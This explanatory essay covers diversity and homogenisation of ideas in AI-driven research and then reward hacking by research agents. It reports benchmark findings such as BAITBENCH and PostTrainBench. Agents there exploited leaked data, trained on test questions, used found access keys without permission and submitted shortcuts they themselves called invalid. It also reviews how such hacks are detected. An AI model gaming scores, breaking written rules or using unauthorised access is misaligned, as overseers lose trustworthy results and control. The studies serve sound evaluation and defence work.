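The philosopher Philip Kitcher described this problem for human scientists in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If everyone works on the theory that the evidence favours, the community may neglect an alternative that a few people should pursue. Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can correct this, because a scientist on a neglected approach has fewer rivals to share the credit with.

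In the example, suppose the agents on a successful approach share a prize of 1 equally. Two agents on the first approach can each expect 0.25, so one would gain by moving to the second, where it could expect 0.3. But if the second approach had only a 0.2 chance of success, both would stay on the first, even though splitting up would raise the group's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6.

In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) works out a larger case exactly. One of 16 boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers may open one box. Each searcher also gets a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time.

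| What the searchers do | Chance that someone finds the prize |
|---|---|
| Pool the clues and all open the likeliest box | 0.383 |
| Ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 0.500 |
| Pool the clues, choose for themselves and split the prize | 0.599 |
| Each follow their own clue | 0.832 |
| Pool the clues and open the eight likeliest boxes | 0.859 |

Pooling clues makes the group's best guess almost twice as accurate as a guess from a single clue, but if everyone acts on it, the group does worse than if it had no clues and spread out. Splitting the prize helps only partly, because the searchers still open fewer than three different boxes on average. Consensus hurts the group only when the evidence is weak, since with enough good clues everyone would open the right box.

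Nakajima also considers a prize that pays a searcher only if nobody else opened the same box. If each searcher settles on one box and none can gain by switching, the group covers the eight most likely boxes. Science could not adopt this rule as it stands, because it would pay nothing to a laboratory that repeated another's experiment. Opening a box settles what is in it, but experimental results can be wrong, so laboratories need to repeat experiments.

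Searchers who each follow their own private clues do nearly as well as they would under the best plan, but only because the clues are independent. They do worse as more of them copy a common source, and agents that run on the same language model may be doing this.

### Novelty search and the maze

Variety can also help a single search that would otherwise get stuck. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary program altered the neural networks that steered the robots. In the ordinary version, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so robots that entered them scored well, while robots that started along the long route to the goal scored badly.

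Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere new. If $x$ is where the robot stopped and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the nearest stopping points of other robots, past and present, its reward was

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Under novelty search, robots earned almost nothing for stopping in a dead end where many others had already stopped, so the search explored elsewhere. It solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the goal and 4 when they were chosen at random.

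The closed maze helped the search because it limited where a robot could stop, so new stopping places eventually led towards the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could earn credit for novelty by wandering off in any direction, and the search seldom reached the goal.

Research is more like the open maze. A recipe with 20 settings and ten possible values for each has $10^{20}$ versions. Nearly all are new, and most are probably useless. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues rejected diversity as the objective for AutoDiscovery.

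### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods search for candidates that differ from one another and also score well on the goal. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designers choose a few features of the candidates and divide the possible values into cells, and the program keeps the best candidate found in each cell. It makes new candidates by altering the ones it has kept, and it keeps a new one only if its cell is empty or it beats the candidate already there.

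Suppose a search for battery electrolytes has found three oxides that score 9, 8 and 7 and a sulfide that scores 5. A program that kept the best three would drop the sulfide, while one that kept the best of each family would keep the top oxide and the sulfide, and could still test whether changing the sulfide raises its score above 9. Worthless novelty does less harm in this second approach than in novelty search, because a bad candidate is kept only until a better one is found in its family.

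Somebody still has to choose the features. Sorting electrolytes by the colour of their crystals would also produce a varied collection, but probably not a useful one. Adding every feature that might matter isn't practical, since ten features with ten levels each make 10 billion cells.

Studies of diversity must choose how to measure the difference between ideas. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a community of researchers and counts the decisions on which two of them differ. Most studies of language models instead measure the distance between texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. But proposals that rest on the same assumption can have quite different embeddings, and changing the one step that matters can leave a proposal's embedding almost the same.

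### How alike are the models' ideas?

Bisht and colleagues used embeddings to test whether consulting several language models produces more variety than consulting one. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 papers on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses extending each paper. The table shows the average similarity between hypotheses, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

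| Papers | Same model, repeated | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 |

They also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. To get it, a program puts the similarities between $n$ ideas in a matrix, divides by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

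Two identical ideas count as 1, two unrelated ideas count as 2, and a pair with a similarity of 0.64 counts as about 1.6. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

Some similarity is inevitable because all the hypotheses extended the same paper. The test also compares models only with one another, and people might have produced similar ideas from the same text.

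Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared the diversity of AI-generated ideas with that of human papers. They collected 219,655 ideas from five language models in five agent systems. The systems generated each idea from five related papers and had instructions to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. When the two ideas came from different models, the average distance was 0.570, still less than between human papers.

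Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers than the human papers that later cited those starting papers were. The set-up may explain part of this, since the human authors could also draw on their own data, equipment and years of reading.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) has some evidence that the extra human variety was worth having, which the distances alone don't show. Human theories were more varied than AI theories, and combining many people's predictions improved accuracy more than combining predictions from the same number of AIs. On one kind of prediction, where a single AI was only slightly better than a single person, the human group was sometimes more accurate than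 the AI group.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) finds that AI agents analysing data can choose methods as varied as those of human analysts. Variety may be easier to achieve in methods than in hypotheses, because an analyst picks from many standard methods, all well represented in the training data.

### How preference training can reduce variety

Bisht and colleagues think that preference training contributes to the similarity. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses and then train the model to give the kind people prefer. A common objective is to maximise

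$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the predicted rating of response $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best solution gives each response a probability of

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model proposes a familiar idea and an unusual one equally often, and raters prefer the familiar one 73% of the time, which is a one-point lead under the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\beta=1$, the trained model proposes the familiar idea 73% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, so the unusual idea almost disappears even though raters preferred it 27% of the time.

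Experiments support the direction of this effect. Kirk and colleagues (2023, cited in Bisht and colleagues) found that preference training measurably reduced the variety of models' output. Using scientists as raters might not help, because Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer ideas like their own.

The 12-model test doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from preference training. The models also learned from much the same scientific literature, which could make their ideas alike even without that training. Testing the same models before and after preference training would help separate the two causes.

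Bisht and colleagues suggest training models to reproduce the whole spread of raters' opinions instead of favouring the majority's choice. They also propose a public register where AI systems would record each hypothesis before testing it. Developers could then reward a model for proposing a hypothesis that isn't already registered. Asking more agents to criticise and rank the ideas is less promising, since they can only choose among ideas the model has already produced.

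### Has AI narrowed science itself?

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for narrowing in published research. Bisht and colleagues cited this study as evidence of the McNamara fallacy. The study covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning.

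Besides publishing more papers and receiving more citations, scientists who used AI began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues drew samples of AI papers and other papers, turned each paper into an embedding $p_i$, and found the distance from the sample's centre $c$ to its farthest paper:

$$\mathrm{KE}=\max_i\lVert p_i-c\rVert$$

The median for AI papers was 4.63% lower. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, so it can't simply reflect which sciences adopted AI first.

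Hao and colleagues measured a difference between two groups of papers, which they describe as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole has not lost 4.63% of its range. The gap would also exist if scientists on data-rich topics took up AI and went on studying what they would have studied anyway. Of the factors Hao and colleagues examined, only the availability of data seemed to explain where scientists used AI. A topic's earlier impact and its funding priority made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

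AlphaFold provides a better test of cause, because it suddenly supplied predicted structures for proteins that had none. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared research on these proteins with research on proteins whose structures biologists already knew. Basic research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second, so in this case AI moved scientists towards neglected subjects. Early-stage drug development did not shift in this way. The result fits Hao and colleagues' explanation, since researchers again moved towards subjects with available data, but this time AI had created data for the less-studied proteins.

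### When agents crowd onto the same work

A team of agents can converge on the same ideas much faster than a scientific field can. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model, the Advisor, sets tasks for three Workers that improve a piece of software. In three runs, the researchers withheld the Advisor's instructions from the Workers. In one of these, the Advisor had proposed three different tasks, but all three Workers wrote the same missing feature, and none of their versions raised the score. The other two runs had similar overlaps.

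Telling each agent to choose at random would not fully solve this. Suppose there are $N$ directions, only one of them works, and each of $N$ agents picks one at random. *MELD* (2026) gives the chance that nobody picks the right one as

$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^N$$

Two agents succeed 75% of the time, and ten agents succeed about 65%. If a coordinator gives each agent a different direction, one of them always succeeds.

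Seeing other agents' choices can make crowding worse. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, asked 1,000 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol which of 114 economics papers they would read in full. Half of them, in five groups of 100, could see how many earlier members of their group had picked each paper. Together, these agents chose 73 different papers, while the other half, who lacked this information, chose 90. In a second experiment, Chupilkin added five invented selections to randomly chosen papers at the start, and the share of later agents that picked those papers rose from 14% to 60%.

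Hiding the counts would remove that effect but not the preferences the agents already share. One paper was on every agent's list in both conditions.

Isolating agents from one another also has drawbacks. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a full team of agents reduced a small language model's error from 0.998 to 0.9777. Six agents that couldn't see one another's work reduced it only to 0.9833, although they also ran fewer experiments (50 compared with 71). The isolated agents that made progress had followed separate paths, and their improvements were incompatible.

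Agents therefore seem to need one another's results but different tasks. *Agora* (2026), a system in which agents build on a shared record of experiments, is designed to provide both. An agent that starts from the best result so far is usually starting where every other agent does, so Agora ranks starting points by their score, how many later experiments already build on them, and how many near-copies of them exist. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) applies a similar idea to human researchers. Its system picks a suggestion that suits each person and penalizes overlap with its suggestions to others.

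A coordinator can only assign directions that somebody has thought of. In the earlier electrolyte example, one agent could test the grain boundaries and another the impurity, and neither would discover the bad contact. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends reserving some effort for work that could expose a mistake common to all the other projects. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests doing this by requiring every $k$th hypothesis to use a mechanism nobody has tried, however unlikely the agent thinks it is to work. The suggestion is based on a single run, and nobody has yet measured how large $k$ should be.

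## Research agents that raise the score without doing the research

Dividing work among agents helps only if each agent does the research it reports. An agent can sometimes raise its score without doing that research. This happens for one of two reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

One cause is an incomplete objective, where the builder leaves out something they care about and the agent optimises only what was written. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, illustrates this with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things under tables. The chemical-plant program had the same problem, adding useless equipment because purity was its only objective. Sometimes the reward is sound, but the environment allows actions that the builders thought impossible.

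An agent can also raise its score by breaking the rules, ignoring a requirement that the builder did write down. Adding a missing requirement can repair an incomplete objective, but in this case the objective already includes the requirement. To tell rule-breaking from an incomplete objective, an investigator has to know what the instructions said and whether the agent recognised the shortcut as a violation.

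### Why automated research invites shortcuts

An agent that runs machine-learning experiments can usually read and write files, run any code it likes and work for hours to improve a single score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) says that many possible actions, a loosely defined aim and broad permissions make such work prone to reward hacking. The agent can often access the verifier too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a separate machine computes the score on held-out data, an agent may be able to read the scoring code, or guess how it works, and tailor its solution to the metric.

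*PostTrainBench* tests agents on improving small language models. Some agents trained their models on the test questions, submitted a model that someone else had already trained, or found access keys and used them without permission.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

Prasad and colleagues built BAITBENCH to measure how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. Each task has a training set and a public test set, with 50 numerical features per row. The agent edits a program, scores it on the public test set and repeats until its time runs out. The researchers keep a hidden test set on which the shortcut fails. There are three kinds of task:

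- **Shared sources:** rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test set. An agent can look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it.
- **Near-copies:** every row in the public test set has near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
- **No signal:** the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is 50% accuracy and a report that there is nothing to find.

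In the first kind of task, the features explain about 40% of the variation in the answers, the source explains another 40%, and the remaining 20% is noise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest error an agent can honestly reach, using only the features, is $\sqrt{0.4+0.2}\approx0.77$. Averaging a source's four training rows reduces the error on the public test to $\sqrt{0.2+0.2/4}=0.5$. The hidden test uses new sources, so this advantage disappears there.

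Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks. In half of them, agents were also told not to rely on leaked data, duplicates, shared sources or similar shortcuts, and to report any they suspected. Two language models then judged whether each final solution was reward hacking.

| Agent | All runs (%) | Without the rule (%) | With the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
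| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Average | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The rule lowered the average shortcut rate by only 6.2 points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for most of that drop. DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%. The averages also depend on the mix of tasks, because agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of shared-source runs but only 16.3% of no-signal runs. Newer models have since replaced several of these and may behave differently.

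The two conditions come close to separating agents that followed an incomplete objective from agents that broke a rule. Without the rule, the instructions set the best possible score as the goal and barred agents from using the test answers directly, but not from using shared sources. A shop may reasonably use a customer's past purchases to predict the next one, so an agent that did something similar was arguably following an incomplete objective. With the rule, the instructions named that shortcut, so 54% is the better estimate of rule-breaking. It is still rough, because the judges' definition of reward hacking included ordinary optimisation that ended up fitting a flawed score.

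Some agents knew what they were doing. In 59% of the 681 runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs in which an agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule. The rule raised the share of runs in which the agent openly called the method invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%, but those agents submitted it anyway. In a smaller test, the researchers asked agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was about 56% with or without the labels.

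### Counting shortcuts without a judge

BAITBENCH's two judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but on 25 mostly difficult runs that people had also labelled, each judge matched the human label only 19 times.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, do without judges. They surround a text game with a simulated file system and plant shortcuts in it, such as a file containing the solution, a flaw in the game's code or, in two-player games, access to the opponent's instructions. A program flags every use. Let $h(o,a)$ be 1 if action $a$, taken after observation $o$, uses a planted shortcut, and 0 otherwise. The hack rate is the probability that an agent uses at least one during a series of games:

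$$\text{hack rate}=\Pr\Big[\max_t h(o_t,a_t)=1\Big]$$

Across 12 models and 21 games, played in series of three, the average rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Anyone who repeats the test will apply the same definition, which is an advantage over asking a language model. But the program can count only the shortcuts that somebody planted, and a rate from word games and puzzles can't be applied to research.

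Even an exact count of actions doesn't show what the agent intended. The standard instructions didn't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open one out of curiosity or trigger a code flaw by accident. Code flaws account for about half of the 17.2%. Two of the weaker players, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B, triggered them in 40% and 36% of series and never used any other kind of shortcut, which could mean they were only making illegal moves. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won most often without shortcuts, also triggered them in 36% of series, so clumsy play probably isn't the whole explanation.

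Further experiments give better evidence of rule-breaking. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade shortcuts, five models used them less often but did not stop. In longer series, a model that had used a shortcut once almost always did so again, which is hard to explain as an accident.

### What Aligning Autoresearch found

Li and colleagues, a Meta-led team, give no overall rate for reward hacking. They report that in early trials on long machine-learning projects, agents "rarely hacked" when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. This seems to conflict with BAITBENCH's results, but every BAITBENCH task contained an easy shortcut, and using it could look much like ordinary modelling.

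Prasad and colleagues' trial runs also suggest that prohibitions can work. They saw no cheating in four runs of PostTrainBench with its usual rules, which forbid specific acts such as training on test data. After they removed four of the rules, agents cheated in four of five runs. The runs were few and varied in length, but agents may obey a ban on a specific act more easily than a general demand for validity.

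Li and colleagues also studied what people contribute in a task where an agent had to create a test for other research agents. Lower scores by those agents counted as better because they were taken to mean the test was harder. A broken or impossible test would also produce low scores, so five language-model judges checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the design, scored on the best version from each run.

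| Subject of the test | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging authors' replies to peer reviewers | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging authors' replies to peer reviewers | Detailed plan and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | Detailed plan and selected sources | 84.4 |

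Human advice also helped one agent that had stalled while building a test about repairing faulty training code. The researchers continued its run both with and without three practical instructions from a person. The agent's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 64.2 on the best test built with the advice and 88.1 on the best test built without it.

Each version had only ten tasks, the results come from single runs, and the unaided agent chose a different subject. The detailed plans also came with selected sources, so the gain could come from the plans or the sources. Still, the results suggest that people can supply missing parts of an objective by specifying what would make a test worth building. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether this guidance makes agents less likely to break rules.

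### Held-out tests and their limits

BAITBENCH's hidden tests show how useful held-out data can be. In the two kinds of task with numerical answers, every solution judged to be reward hacking had a larger error on the hidden test than on the public one. The median increase was 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the other solutions. The gains on the public test therefore did not hold on new data, though this doesn't independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges had seen the hidden scores.

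The public test set was also separate from the training data, but it did not reveal the shortcuts because the two sets shared sources and near-copies. A random split would therefore not have been enough, and someone had to realise that a fair test needed new sources. In the laboratory, that might mean testing a prediction on a new family of materials, which costs much more than setting aside existing measurements.

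A held-out test also becomes less reliable if an agent can keep checking its score. Suppose an agent submits 100 sets of random guesses for 20 coin flips. Its best set will get about 77% right on average, although the agent has learned nothing. With 20,000 coin flips, the best set will get only about 51% right. Builders can therefore use a larger test, limit the number of attempts or keep a final test that the agent can take only once. A larger test requires more data, and the other two options give the agent less feedback.

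### Checks by another party

An outside check can catch faults that the original test missed. Li and colleagues describe how PostTrainBench's maintainers audited their leaderboard again after finding that agents had cheated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed help from the human maintainer of a contest to train models quickly to separate legitimate improvements from brittle ones. Neither case shows what share of such faults outside review catches.

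Finding reward hacks mainly requires expert time. In HackBench, a collection of 169 research transcripts containing reward hacking, the median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. Li and colleagues found 41 of these cases in real runs and made the other 128 by inserting hacks into real transcripts, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common hacking is.

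They used it to test whether language models could do the reading. If $P$ is the share of flagged commands that really were part of a hack and $R$ is the share of hacking commands that the model flagged, the score for a transcript is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 64.9 out of 100. It found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were actually hacks. Every transcript contained a hack, so the test doesn't show how often a model would flag commands when the agent hadn't hacked.

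Replication can catch more than reading a transcript, but only if whoever replicates the work changes the right things. Running the same program on the same data would exactly reproduce a score inflated by a data leak. A second team that collects its own data is much more likely to expose the leak, though in laboratory science that could double the cost of the result.

### Rewarding the process as well as the result

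The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that a reward based only on the final state leaves earlier steps unconstrained. It suggests strict limits and rubrics (written criteria for judging the work).

Li and colleagues' test-building experiment gives some evidence for this. The fifth version of the test about replies to reviewers was the hardest so far, with Muse Spark scoring 47.4, but it failed the feasibility check. The program went back to the third version and later produced one that was harder still, at 43.5, and passed every check. A program that selected only for difficulty would have built on the faulty version. The checks required written criteria and five extra judgments per version. Muse Spark both built and judged the tests, so as judge it may have missed the same flaws it missed as builder.

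A score for good process is also a proxy for good research. In BAITBENCH, the rule against shortcuts made agents describe their work more candidly, even when the solution they submitted still used the shortcut. A reward for candid reporting would have risen in those runs even though the research was no better.

Scientists want to inspect the process themselves. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) draws on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several said they checked AI-generated answers against the original papers instead of trusting summaries. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that scientists may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files or data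 it used.

Ai2 groups the interviewees' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It proposes testing whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence or opens files it has no permission to use, but it hasn't developed these tests yet. Interviews with seventeen people from an existing research network can't establish how common these views are, but *From Overload to Insights* (2026) reports similar views. Participants in that study were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. The agent also showed them a checklist of planned steps before it acted, so they could change the plan.

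### When the rule is already written

An agent that ignores one written rule may ignore a more detailed one, so rules also need enforcement, especially when developers use the scores to train the next model.

Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of $h$ and a forbidden shortcut earns $c$. If checks catch the shortcut with probability $q$ and reduce its reward to zero, training still favours the shortcut whenever

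$$(1-q)\,c>h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<1-\frac hc$$

With no checks, $q$ is zero and the written rule has no effect on the reward. If the shortcut earns 0.9 and honest work earns 0.6, the checks must catch more than a third of violations for honest work to earn more on average. On a harder problem where honest work earns only 0.1, they must catch more than 89%.

In experiments on finished models, Roth and colleagues similarly found that most models used shortcuts more often as games got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use software tools, also found that models with almost no violations on standard tasks committed more on harder versions. This is especially worrying in discovery, where most honest attempts fail.

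Removing the opportunity to cheat avoids having to catch the agent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the violation rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. This works for files and tools the agent doesn't need, but it wouldn't work for BAITBENCH's shortcuts, which are in the data the agent has to study.
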